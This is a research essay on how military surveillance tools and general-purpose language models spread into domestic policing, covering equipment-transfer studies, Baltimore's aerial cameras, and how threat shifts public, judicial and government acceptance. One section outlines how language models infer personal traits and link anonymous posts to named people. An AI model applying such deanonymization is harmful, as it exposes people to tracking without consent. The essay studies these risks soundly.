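Mummolo also compared about 9,000 American police agencies, each with its own record, across 2000, 2004 and 2008. Gaining a SWAT team was associated with 6.5% more violent crime. When the model allowed each agency to follow its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3% and was no longer statistically significant. Mummolo found no evidence that the teams reduced crime or protected officers. The teams may also reduce goodwill toward police. In two survey experiments, people who saw a news story with a picture of heavily militarised officers thought the city had more crime than people who saw the same story with officers in ordinary uniform. The gap was large in one experiment but only about two points out of 100 in the other, which had many more respondents.

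Two papers in the same 2021 issue of *Nature Human Behaviour* then showed how bad the transfer records were. One of them, *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (Gunderson and colleagues, 2021), re-examined the claim that the equipment reduces crime. It used agency-level data and found no evidence of a fall in crime. The earlier papers had used county totals, although individual agencies receive the equipment. If crime fell in a city while a suburban force in the same county received armoured vehicles, an analysis of county totals would attribute the city's improvement to the vehicles. *Re-evaluating police militarization*, Mummolo's commentary on the two 2021 papers, explains that errors of this kind seem to have driven the earlier results.

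In the other paper, the political scientist Kenneth Lowande followed individual items through 22 versions of the federal inventory. The inventory lists only what agencies currently hold, but researchers had treated it as a record of what they had received. Police return, destroy and swap equipment, and about one weapon in five was gone within five years. University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) reports that more than 15,000 controlled items, such as weapons and vehicles, disappear from the inventories in a typical quarter.

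Lowande used a recall to get a cleaner test of whether military equipment affects crime and officer safety. In 2015 the Obama administration ordered police to return certain classes of military weapons and vehicles, but some places were exempt for reasons that probably had nothing to do with policing. Afterwards, crime and officer safety were essentially the same in departments that lost equipment as in similar departments that did not.

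Lowande's findings also weaken the case against the programme. The University of Michigan says the same flaws affect studies that found military equipment makes police more violent. The four-state study also used county totals, so it probably shares the problem that Gunderson and colleagues found in the crime papers. The recall is the most convincing evidence, but it tested the effect of losing some items after years of training with them, which may differ from the effect of never having had them. *1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization*, a later attempt to build an open database, still found that researchers know little about how much equipment agencies have or how they use it.

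Nobody disputes that military weapons reached domestic agencies, but their effect on policing is uncertain even though the government kept a list of them. An agency's account with an AI company appears on no such list, so researchers may have less data for studying its effects.

### A wartime camera over Baltimore

During the Iraq war, the US Air Force developed aircraft cameras that photographed a whole city about once a second. When a roadside bomb exploded, analysts could run the images backwards to see where the people who planted it had come from. Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer who worked on one of these systems, later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems to sell the method to police.

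Baltimore's police tried aerial surveillance in 2016 without telling the public, using money from private donors. They tried it again openly in 2020, when a company's planes photographed about 90% of the city during daylight for six months. Each person appeared as a single pixel, so the images didn't show faces. After a shooting, robbery or carjacking, analysts traced where the people leaving the scene went and where they had come from. Police could then use street cameras and number-plate readers to identify them.

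Local activists sued. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (June 2021), the federal appeals court for the region ruled that searching the images without a warrant was unconstitutional, because they allowed police to reconstruct people's movements over weeks. The court relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of phone location records, as Just Security explains. The dissenting judges thought the ruling deprived a violent city of a tool it had chosen.

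The planes had already stopped flying the previous October, and the city had cancelled its contract before the court ruled. The ruling barred police from using the images they still had and made a repeat much less likely.

Baltimore's 2020 aerial surveillance program was a response to more than 300 murders a year, not a foreign threat, but it used technology developed with funding for the Iraq war. Analysts had to follow the dots that represented people, which is one reason police kept the system for serious crimes. Software that followed every dot automatically would remove that limit, although this is an inference from an older system, and tracking single pixels through a crowd is hard for software too.

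### People, offices and suppliers

Military methods can also reach domestic agencies through people who know them. Ralph Van Deman did intelligence work in the American-occupied Philippines, then came home and lobbied for a similar programme. The Independent Institute's *Coercive Foreign Policies and the Boomerang Effect* reports that this programme later spied on Americans who opposed entering the First World War. Los Angeles police chiefs based the first SWAT teams on what they had learned about special units in the Second World War and Vietnam. O'Connor mentions another case from the book, in which a soldier joined the Chicago police and tortured suspects with methods that included "the Vietnam Special".

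Coyne and Hall's example of the organisational channel is the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. They credit its head, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, with building the institutional support that drones needed to enter domestic operations. Such influence is hard to prove, because drones were also getting cheaper and border agencies had their own reasons to want them. The 1033 programme is a clearer example of how an organisation keeps a transfer going. Congress created a temporary power to deal with drugs, which outlasted two expiry dates and came to cover terrorism as well.

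Suppliers may be the most important route by which military AI reaches domestic agencies. McNutt's company took the camera method from Iraq to Baltimore without the Air Force having to transfer it. Palantir, with customers in both intelligence and immigration enforcement, is a much larger example. Such a company has good reason to sell to both, and it can offer the next customer the improvements it made for the last. Public money also helps, since police can buy military-style equipment with federal homeland security and justice grants as well as their own budgets, according to the Defense Logistics Agency.

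### One model for foreign and domestic work

All these routes involve a transfer from the military to the police, which is often unnecessary with a general-purpose LLM. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. The same companies sell similar models to businesses, police forces and the public. The technology started in the civilian world and reached soldiers and police at about the same time.

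An intelligence analyst could give a model thousands of intercepted messages from a war zone and ask it to list everyone who seems to be arranging transport for an armed group. An analyst at a domestic agency could replace the messages with posts from a protest movement and change a few words of the request. Older systems made this switch harder because, according to Just Security, analysts first had to sort information into categories such as names and phone numbers.

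This makes migration harder to identify, because a police force with its own subscription to a commercial model can do what the military does without receiving anything from it. Migration still occurs when a dataset, a set of instructions or an experienced analyst moves from the military to a domestic agency. But a researcher who counted only such moves would miss much of the growth in domestic use, and would probably underestimate how similar foreign and domestic surveillance had become.

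AI also changes what an external threat can contribute. The boomerang effect depends on governments developing methods abroad that they could not develop at home, but companies now do most AI development without a war. A threat can still bring money and legal powers to collect data, and make the public more willing to accept both. An AI model is of little use to domestic agencies without records to analyse, so access to data, through interception or commercial brokers, is likely to become the main obstacle. More specialised military AI, such as software trained to recognise vehicles in drone footage, still has to reach these agencies by one of the older routes.

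### How a model gets from text to a name

LLMs can infer personal details that people never state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer never names a city, but a model trained on enough text can link hook turns, a traffic manoeuvre, to Melbourne. In the study, LLMs inferred traits such as location, income and sex from 520 real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models were roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people. Just Security cites other studies in which LLMs accurately inferred people's political ideology from text that did not mention it.

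Traits narrow down who an anonymous user might be, and linking the account to a known person then identifies them. Lermen and colleagues, whose agent named 67% of a group of Hacker News users, also tested a method that works on large collections of accounts. An LLM reads all of an anonymous account's posts and extracts clues such as a job, a city or a hobby. The system converts the clues into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and finds the known people whose numbers are closest. Another LLM compares the best candidates with the original posts and either picks one or gives no match. At its best, the system linked 68% of accounts, and 90% of the matches it offered were correct. The best method without LLMs linked almost none at that level of accuracy.

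Removing names from text before publishing it may not be enough either. In December 2025 Anthropic released interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available LLMs that could search the web. The models linked six of the interviews to specific published research, which revealed the likely authors.

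People who write little or hide carefully would be harder to find than the people in these experiments. But a state may hold private messages and location records that the researchers did not have, so an intelligence agency might be able to do more than the experiments showed.

### The cost of reading 100,000 files

During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a domestic intelligence programme with about 1,500 agents that kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Those two numbers allow a rough estimate of how much labour an LLM would save, though the rest of the estimate rests on assumptions.

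| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100,000 | Reported minimum |
| Length of a file | 50 pages of 500 words | Assumed |
| Time for a person to read and summarise a file | 2 hours | Assumed: 100 minutes at 250 words a minute, plus 20 minutes of writing |
| Analyst's cost and working year | $50 an hour, 2,000 hours | Assumed, at present-day pay |
| Tokens (word fragments that models process) | 4 for every 3 words | Rule of thumb |
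| Length of the model's summary | 500 words | Assumed |
| Price of the model | $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written | Assumed |

Analysts would need 200,000 hours to do the job, which is 100 years of work for one person and costs $10 million. The model would read about 3.3 billion tokens and write about 67 million, for roughly $18,000, or about 18 cents a file instead of $100. Even at ten times that price, the model would be more than 50 times cheaper than the analysts. A separate estimate, based on the Hacker News agent, which also searched the web, is $100,000 to $400,000 for 100,000 people.

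An LLM would probably not have transformed the Army's programme, because reading the files once would have taken its 1,500 agents only about 133 hours each, or a little over three weeks. Their main work was presumably collecting the information by attending meetings and infiltrating groups, which an LLM does not do. An LLM would save much more labour now, because governments get so much information without agents, from posts and from records they buy.

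The model makes the most difference when files have to be reread. Asking a new question of all the files every week would take 5,200 full-time analysts, more than three times the programme's entire staff. The model would do it for just under $1 million a year. The number of files also stops being much of an obstacle. Reading a file of the same length on each of about 340 million Americans once would take 340,000 analyst-years. The model would cost about $62 million, which a large agency could afford.

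### False alarms and who checks them

The estimate leaves out the cost of checking the model's work. Suppose the model flags one file in 20 and an analyst spends two hours on each flag. The checking would take 10,000 hours and cost $500,000, more than 25 times what the model cost. An agency that is short of staff would be tempted to check less.

Models make mistakes, and they often sound certain when they do. Just Security quotes OpenAI's own warning that a 2023 model "can be confidently wrong in its predictions". It also cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Newer models are more accurate than the 2023 one, but a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at recognising when it is wrong.

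When a tool moves from a war zone to a peaceful country, a larger share of the people it flags are flagged wrongly, even if the tool works just as well. Suppose a hypothetical system catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a war zone where 2,000 people out of 100,000 are enemy fighters, it flags 1,800 of them and 980 others, so about two flags in three are right. In a city at home where 100 people out of 100,000 are dangerous, it flags 90 of them and 999 others, so more than nine flags in ten are wrong. An agency that judged the system by its record abroad would greatly underestimate the share of wrong flags at home.

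Human review is supposed to catch these mistakes, but people tend to treat a computer's output as correct, a habit called automation bias. Just Security argues that agencies' incentives add to it, since an analyst may have more to fear from ignoring a flag that turns out to be right than from acting on one that is wrong. A person wrongly flagged might lose an immigration benefit on security grounds or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

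## Does threat change what citizens, courts and governments accept?

Cheap software removes much of the expense that once kept governments from searching their residents' records. The remaining obstacles are largely voters, judges and procurement officials, who can refuse to go along. Most studies of how threat affects these groups have found that it weakens their resistance, at least for a while. But most of these studies concern the threat of terrorism or unrest, and hardly any concern military AI.

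Reactions to terrorism are a poor guide to reactions to a foreign army. An army masses troops or missiles outside the border, so the tools for watching it are aimed abroad. Terrorists may live among the people they attack, which gives a government an obvious reason to search for them at home. People who accept more surveillance after a bombing would not necessarily accept it because a neighbouring state had moved its tanks.

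### Tolerance of unpopular groups

In this research, political tolerance means willingness to extend basic liberties to one's enemies. Surveys often measure it by asking people which group they like least and whether they would let that group, for example, hold a demonstration.

A 2007 article by Marc Hutchison and Douglas Gibler comes closest to measuring the effect of a foreign military threat across countries. It compared surveys from about thirty countries and found that people were less willing to grant rights to groups they disliked if their country faced a threat to its territory, which fits Gibler's theory of territorial threat. Hutchison's doctoral dissertation, *The Contextual Elements of Political Tolerance* (2007), found that the effect of a long history of democracy on tolerance depends on the type of political institutions a country has.

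Thousands of people answered these surveys, but threat varies by country, so the comparison rests on about thirty cases. Countries with contested borders also tend to differ from safe ones in other ways that could affect tolerance, such as wealth and the age of their democracy. With so few countries, researchers can adjust for only some of these differences.

Following one country over time avoids much of this problem. In *The Impact of Persistent Terrorism on Political Tolerance*, Peffley, Hutchison and Shamir (2015) studied Israel between 1980 and 2011, a period with hundreds of terrorist attacks. According to the University of Kentucky (2016), they could draw on 18 surveys of the Israeli public that Michal Shamir had conducted. They wanted to separate the short-term effect of attacks from the slower influence of living in a democracy, which researchers generally expect to make people more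 tolerant.

*Terrorism and Political Tolerance Toward "Fellow Travelers"*, a 2022 follow-up by the same team, examined which groups people tolerate less when terrorism increases. The surveys asked people about their least-liked group and about whether Arab citizens of Israel should be allowed to demonstrate. Tolerance fell as terrorism increased, and it was always lower for the Arab groups that people liked least than for Arab citizens in general. Terrorism also made right-wing Israelis much less tolerant of Arab groups and Jewish leftist groups that they disliked, but had a much weaker effect on left-wing Israelis. Suspicion therefore extended to Jewish political opponents as well as people who shared the attackers' ethnicity, which is roughly what one would expect from the research on "fifth column" accusations.

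The Israeli results are more convincing than the cross-national ones on whether threat comes before intolerance, but they also have weaknesses. Attacks may push some people to the political right, so the "rightists" in a violent year may be partly different people from those in a quiet one. Waves of terrorism also tend to coincide with other events, such as failed peace talks. Finally, the team measured only terrorism, although Israel also faced hostile armies and, in 1991, Iraqi missiles, so the results are little evidence of how Israelis would have reacted to armies and missiles alone.

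Conflict inside a country seems to have a similar effect. Hutchison (2014), in *The Independent Effects of Civil Conflict on Domestic Political Tolerance*, compared 32 countries and found lower tolerance in those with civil conflict. If territorial threat, terrorism and civil conflict all reduce tolerance, people may become less tolerant of opponents whenever they are frightened, whether or not the threat is external. Attitudes to surveillance may also differ from political tolerance, since a person might let a disliked group march and still want the police to film it.

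### What Americans would give up after 2001

For *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) surveyed a national sample of Americans shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties. This effect depended on trust in government, and people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberties for safety. An attack may therefore give a trusted government more freedom to act than a distrusted one, which matches Friedberg's view that Americans' suspicion of the state limited its growth during the Cold War.

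Davis and Silver measured how threatened people felt, not how much danger they were in. Someone who already favoured tough policing might report more fear, in which case the fear would not have caused the attitude. Everyone in the survey had also just experienced the same attack, so there was no comparison group of Americans who had not.

Surveys taken after the September 11 attacks seem to conflict on whether Americans would accept limits on civil liberties. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, yet a majority would not give up civil liberties for more security. But in a late 2001 poll of 603 people by National Public Radio, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School, substantial majorities supported every listed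 law enforcement power except detaining terrorist suspects indefinitely without charge.

Wording probably explains part of the gap. The radio poll asked whether people would support broader police powers "in order to reduce the threat of terrorism", without mentioning any loss of liberty. The Michigan State survey asked people to weigh liberty against security. Governments usually present new powers the way the radio poll did, so its results may be a better guide to what the public will accept.

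How long the effect lasts matters for the ratchet claim. Davis and Silver's *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs* describes a project that interviewed people in three waves between 2001 and 2004. beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* reported on the second wave, in which 679 people answered again between January and May 2003. More than a year after the September 11 attacks, they were still fearful and willing to concede some rights.

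Surges in support for a president are temporary. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) lists 16 occasions since the start of the Second World War on which a president's approval rose by at least ten points. International events caused 14 of them, and the surges lasted between 5 and 41 weeks. The largest followed the September 11 attacks, when George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% to 86% within a week. A government that wants new powers has good reason to ask for them in the first few weeks of a surge, because a law passed then can stay in force after the public mood has changed.

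### Does a rival like China have the same effect?

Experiments can avoid some of the problems with ordinary surveys because researchers decide at random who hears about a threat. The best available test involving a foreign military rival is *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025), which examined how such threats affect support for civil liberties in a polarised country. The study gave a representative sample of 3,281 US citizens descriptions of a potential conflict with China, and randomly varied whom the descriptions were attributed to. Bin Oslan argues that people take their view of a foreign threat from their party, and will accept weaker liberties if politicians on their own side call for them in the name of national security.

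If that argument is right, the size of the foreign threat may matter less than who describes it. This would help explain why Kuehn and Levy found that threats have no fixed political effect until someone interprets them. But reading a few paragraphs about a possible war is a very weak substitute for facing an actual one. The experiment also concerned civil liberties in general and did not test whether people would accept the police using a military AI system.

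Opinion polls show that a foreign rival can change whether Americans accept AI weapons. Gallup reported in 2025 that four in ten Americans thought it very likely that foreign governments would carry out AI-enabled attacks within two decades, and another 44% thought it somewhat likely. Support for the US military developing AI weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. This arms-race reasoning may not carry over to domestic surveillance, because watching one's own residents does not obviously help to match a Chinese weapon.

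Americans seem much more wary of domestic surveillance. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, during the US government's dispute with Anthropic. A majority would let companies keep their technology from uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said that companies must give the military full access. Asked about penalising Anthropic, 47% called it government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security. Opinion was closer on using emergency laws to force companies to comply, with 45% opposed and 35% in favour. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reported that 76% of people in another poll worried that AI could allow unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. That poll was by Americans for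 Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI safeguards.

These polls asked everyone about the same situation, so they can't show how opinion would change if the country were in more danger. But they suggest that, without a vivid enemy, an appeal to national security persuades about a third of Americans or fewer.

One experiment involved a surveillance system much like a data-integration platform, but the threat was domestic. In late 2022 Michael Rochlitz and a colleague told Americans about a hypothetical government system that combined face recognition, video and official databases to find and prosecute people who "violate law and order". Some participants also read that it could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, a 2026 post by Rochlitz's colleague, compares the scenario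 with the technology that immigration agents now use.

A direct test would combine the two designs. It would randomly assign people to read about a hostile foreign army, a terrorist group, or neither, and then ask them whether the police should use a particular AI system. Half of each group would also be told that the armed forces had built the system. This would show whether the threat of a foreign army has its own effect on support for the system, and whether a military origin raises or lowers that support.

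### The Supreme Court in wartime

Lawyers have long disagreed about how courts behave under threat. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution applies equally in war and peace. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it upheld an order that excluded Japanese Americans from parts of the Pacific coast, reasoning that the power to protect the country must match the danger. Most scholars think *Korematsu* describes the Court's wartime behaviour better, but Epstein and colleagues found that these scholars had relied on a handful of famous cases, often without explaining how they chose them.

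Epstein and colleagues collected 3,344 cases about rights and liberties that the US Supreme Court heard between its 1941 and 2001 terms. They recorded whether each case was argued during the Second World War or the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf or Afghanistan. They used the argument date because the justices normally take their first vote within a few days of it. About 23% of the cases were argued in wartime.

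The researchers paired each wartime case with peacetime cases that were as similar as possible in other ways, including the political leanings of the Court, the importance of the case, the lower court's ruling and the year. They used the remaining difference between the paired cases to estimate the effect of war. Comparing all wartime cases with all peacetime ones would be misleading, since a more conservative Court might happen to sit during a war.

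*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* reports that people claiming a violation of their rights before the US Supreme Court were about ten percentage points less likely to win during a war, even in cases unrelated to it. This is a large drop, since such claimants have won about 49% of cases since 1953. Roughly 700 unrelated cases were argued during wars, so a ten-point effect would mean that about 70 of them came out differently. The drop also appeared in cases on free speech and on race and sex discrimination.

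Surprisingly, in cases that arose from a war, such as disputes about the draft or war protests, the researchers found no detectable difference between those heard during the war and those heard after it ended. They suggest that justices avoid weighing liberty against security in these cases because a wrong decision could seriously damage the Court. Instead, the justices ask whether Congress authorised the president's actions.

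A simpler explanation is that there were too few war-related cases to detect an effect. Only 134 cases arose from a war, and the Court heard 62 during the fighting and 72 afterwards. A simple comparison of two groups that small has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it would easily miss a ten-point effect. The evidence that war affects ordinary cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does not affect war-related cases.

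The split between war-related and ordinary cases could still matter for military AI. A challenge to a president's wartime surveillance programme would probably count as war-related, and if the researchers are right, the outcome would depend mostly on what Congress had authorised. But a challenge to police use of the same software on suspected burglars would look like an ordinary criminal case, the kind in which they found that war weakens rights. A foreign war might then make domestic use easier even if the government never mentioned the enemy in court. This is speculation, because the cases studied cover every kind of right and few concern anything like AI.

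Another limitation is that Epstein and colleagues estimated the effect of fighting, not of foreign military threat. They did not count the Cold War as a war, so much of their "peacetime" is a period when the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons aimed at American cities. The effect was consistent in all four terms of the Second World War and small in Vietnam, which posed much less danger to the American homeland. This could mean that danger matters, but the Court was also unusually liberal during the Vietnam years. The Gulf War was too short to supply many cases.

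Terrorism seems to have affected the US Supreme Court's rulings only briefly. Levey (2013), a dissertation on the Court's 1994 to 2004 terms, found that it became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after September 11, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. Because later courts follow earlier rulings, even a brief change in the justices' mood could affect the law for a long time. For this reason, Epstein and colleagues suggest that judges should give wartime precedents less weight in ordinary cases.

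Research on court rulings also leaves out surveillance that never reaches a court. People can't challenge a search they don't know about. Activists in Baltimore were able to sue over the city's aerial cameras because the police had announced the 2020 programme. If governments are more secretive during a war, the cases that judges see may be the less troubling ones.

### Which governments buy surveillance AI

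For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, searched news reports, company documents and academic articles for evidence that governments used AI surveillance. His index covered face recognition, "smart policing" software, and "safe city" systems that connect cameras and sensors across a town. At least 75 of 176 countries had one or more of these. The index did not measure public opinion or court rulings.

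The finding relevant to foreign threats is that 40 of the 50 countries with the highest military spending (80%) used AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). Feldstein thought military spending was a better predictor than the type of government. Liberal democracies were more likely to have the technology (51%) than closed autocracies (37%).

The ranking uses total military spending, which mostly reflects the size of a country's economy, so it doesn't show that countries with dangerous enemies use AI on their residents. For example, a safe country that spends 1.5% of a $2 trillion economy on its military would spend $30 billion, while a threatened country that spends 6% of a $50 billion economy would spend $3 billion. The safe country would rank far higher even though the threatened one spends four times the share of its economy.

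Wealth could then produce the whole correlation in several ways, even without a foreign enemy. Rich countries can afford both fighter jets and camera networks. They also have fast internet connections, digital records and trained staff, without which the software is of little use. Feldstein attributes the low rate in sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer than a quarter of countries had AI surveillance, mostly to technological underdevelopment. Rich countries also have more companies and journalists writing about such purchases, and the index includes only published information. Feldstein mentions both economic capacity and "specific threats of concern" in explaining the pattern, but the index cannot separate their effects.

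If threat does play a part, it may not be a military threat. Feldstein suggests that European democracies acquire the technology to control migration and track terrorists. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) also calls security concerns, "whether external or internal", an important driver of surveillance spending, but its examples are terrorism, insurgency and refugee flows in countries such as India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya.

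The index lists the types of tool each country has and the companies that supply them, but not how much the government uses the tools or whether any began in the armed forces. Feldstein describes surveillance towers in Arizona built by the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems, which had perfected the technology on a barrier between Jerusalem and the West Bank. Marseille bought its cameras and data system in a partnership with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The towers come much closer than the cameras to being military technology moved into domestic use, but the index does not record that difference.

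Feldstein's later version, the *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, 52 of them democracies. Some of the increase of 22 countries since the 2019 count may reflect a change in method rather than new adoption, because the update added social media monitoring and used newer sources. As the technology spreads to nearly every country that can afford it, having it will be weaker evidence about a country's enemies.

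Unver and Ertan (2022) tried to separate wealth from politics in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, using three datasets on AI trade. They found that military spending and income per person were two of the strongest predictors of which countries import American AI, but found no such robust pattern for Chinese AI. If threatened countries simply wanted more AI, military spending should predict imports from China too. The American pattern may have more to do with whom American companies sell to, which the study found was a smaller and richer group of countries.

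The strongest study of this kind examines trouble inside countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI made between 2008 and 2021. Relative to their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products, weak democracies and autocracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI. This pattern doesn't show in the raw counts, where strong democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each, against 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies, because those counts also reflect a country's general demand for new technology. That demand could easily have hidden a pattern among Feldstein's military spenders too.

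Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. These imports had not been rising before the unrest, and imports of other advanced technologies did not jump in the same way, which makes it more likely that the unrest caused the purchases. Mature democracies showed no such response. The data on deals come mainly from company announcements and news reports, so secret purchases are missing, and a mature democracy that makes its own software might respond to unrest without importing anything.

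### What nobody has counted

Sorting the main studies by the threat and the people they examined shows where the evidence is thinnest.

| Threat | Citizens | Courts | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Hutchison and Gibler; bin Oslan | Epstein and colleagues | Feldstein and Unver and Ertan, using military spending as a rough stand-in |
| Terrorism | Davis and Silver; Peffley and colleagues | Levey | None |
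| Conflict or unrest at home | Hutchison | None | Beraja and colleagues |

None of them measures the migration of military AI into domestic use, and no cross-national dataset appears to do so. Feldstein's index and the trade data count technology that police and city governments bought separately together with technology that began in the armed forces, so even a perfect correlation with threat would not show whether threat drives that migration.

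Researchers could adapt the method of Beraja and colleagues to fill the gap. They would list the AI systems that each democracy's military and intelligence agencies had used abroad, and record when, if ever, a domestic agency first used the same software, data or methods. They would also need a measure of foreign threat that varies from year to year and is not based on the defence budget, such as a neighbour's troop movements or claims on territory. Terrorist attacks would have to be recorded separately.

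Finding the tools would be the hardest part, since governments keep many of them secret. For now, the best evidence on how such tools migrate comes from individual countries where leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries have revealed what agencies did.

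## What happened to American wartime surveillance when each threat passed?

The United States has had more leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries about domestic surveillance than most democracies, so researchers can follow particular tools from one emergency to the next. The record covers the two world wars, the Cold War (including Vietnam) and the years after September 2001. The tools were paper files, census tables, copied telegrams and phone logs, not AI, so their history is only indirect evidence about software that can read what an agency collects.

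### An Army office that outlasted the German spies

Ralph Van Deman, Coyne and Hall's main example of a person who brought methods home, learned intelligence work in a guerrilla war. According to Mother Jones, he took charge of the Army's Bureau of Insurgent Records in Manila in February 1901. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, reported that the Army's intelligence staff in Washington consisted of two officers and two clerks when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. Van Deman persuaded the Army to create a Military Intelligence Section that May and became its head. By the end of the war it had 282 officers and 1,159 civilians.

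The section combined army and police from the start. It had field offices in eight American cities, where mobilised civilian policemen carried out security investigations, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). German agents had blown up a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916, but the encyclopedia entry *Surveillance, Domestic* says that military intelligence found few enemy agents and turned its attention to labour unionists, pacifists, socialists and civil rights activists. No statute gave the Army this job, but the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to obstruct recruitment, helped officers treat opposition to the war as a security matter.

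This is the classic case of the boomerang effect, but *A Paranoid State* (Strauss 2012) traces the officers' habits to strikebreaking at home as well as espionage in the Philippines. Van Deman had served in the Ohio National Guard when it put down a miners' strike, years before he went to Manila.

The armistice of November 1918 removed the German threat, but the investigations of radicals continued. They became an embarrassment in late 1922, when newspapers obtained a letter from an Army intelligence officer asking sheriffs in Oregon for information on radical groups and unions. The War Department told its officers to stop. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone also tried to keep federal agencies from investigating people's political opinions.

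Some of the expertise survived. Van Deman retired in 1929 but kept advising Army intelligence until his death, according to *Ralph Van Deman becomes father of modern American military intelligence* (Tagg, 2017), and he built a private collection of files on suspected subversives. During the Second World War, the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps monitored millions of defence industry workers, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*.

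### Census tables and the removal of Japanese Americans

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, President Roosevelt let the Army exclude anyone it chose from parts of the West Coast. The Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. Army commanders on the coast and politicians pushed for this, but the agencies that knew most about Japanese espionage did not. J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, and military intelligence both opposed it, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

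To remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, the Army needed to know where they lived. The Census Bureau had asked about race in 1940, and within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor it was producing tables of the Japanese American population. It later gave the Army counts for small areas, in some places down to the city block, and lent it a senior statistician. The tables contained no names, so they did not breach the confidentiality rules that protected census answers, but they were detailed enough to help the Army plan the removal district by district.

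The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the government share individual census records for war purposes. In 1943 the Census Bureau also gave the Treasury Department, which ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson documented the use of the small-area tables in 2000 and found the evidence about the names in 2007.

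The 1942 case was inward use but not migration, because a civilian dataset moved to the Army. A country that worries only about military software reaching the police could miss this route. Today an army with a data-integration platform could ask for school, health or benefit records and would not need a statistician to combine them. That is an inference from a case involving paper tables, but the case shows that a dataset without names can be enough to find a minority.

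The threat to the West Coast shrank after Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942, but the Army kept Japanese Americans excluded from the coast until January 1945. It lifted the orders after the government learned that the Supreme Court was about to rule against detaining loyal citizens. The power to share census records lapsed in 1947, and the old confidentiality rules returned. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid $20,000 to each surviving internee.

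The Church Committee contrasted the removal of Japanese Americans with the secret programmes it had investigated, because the removal was public and its victims could challenge it in court. They did so in *Korematsu* and lost. Publicity gives people a chance to resist, but that chance may be worth little while the public is frightened and the victims are unpopular.

### SHAMROCK began when the war ended

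Under wartime censorship law, military censors received every international telegram and passed foreign messages of interest on to military intelligence. The arrangement was due to end with the war. On 18 August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to continue it.

The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reconstructs the Army's visit to the telegraph companies from its own memos. An ITT official flatly refused to help. Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled it illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate, and ITT agreed on the same condition. RCA also wanted to hear from the Attorney General. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part. The programme,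 later codenamed SHAMROCK, began within weeks, and no record shows that the Attorney General had given an opinion.

The companies kept worrying about prosecution. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office asked Congress to legalise the programme. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped it to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. SHAMROCK then ran for another 26 years with no known further assurance to the companies. Louis Tordella, the National Security Agency (NSA) official in charge of it, believed that no president after Truman had known about it.

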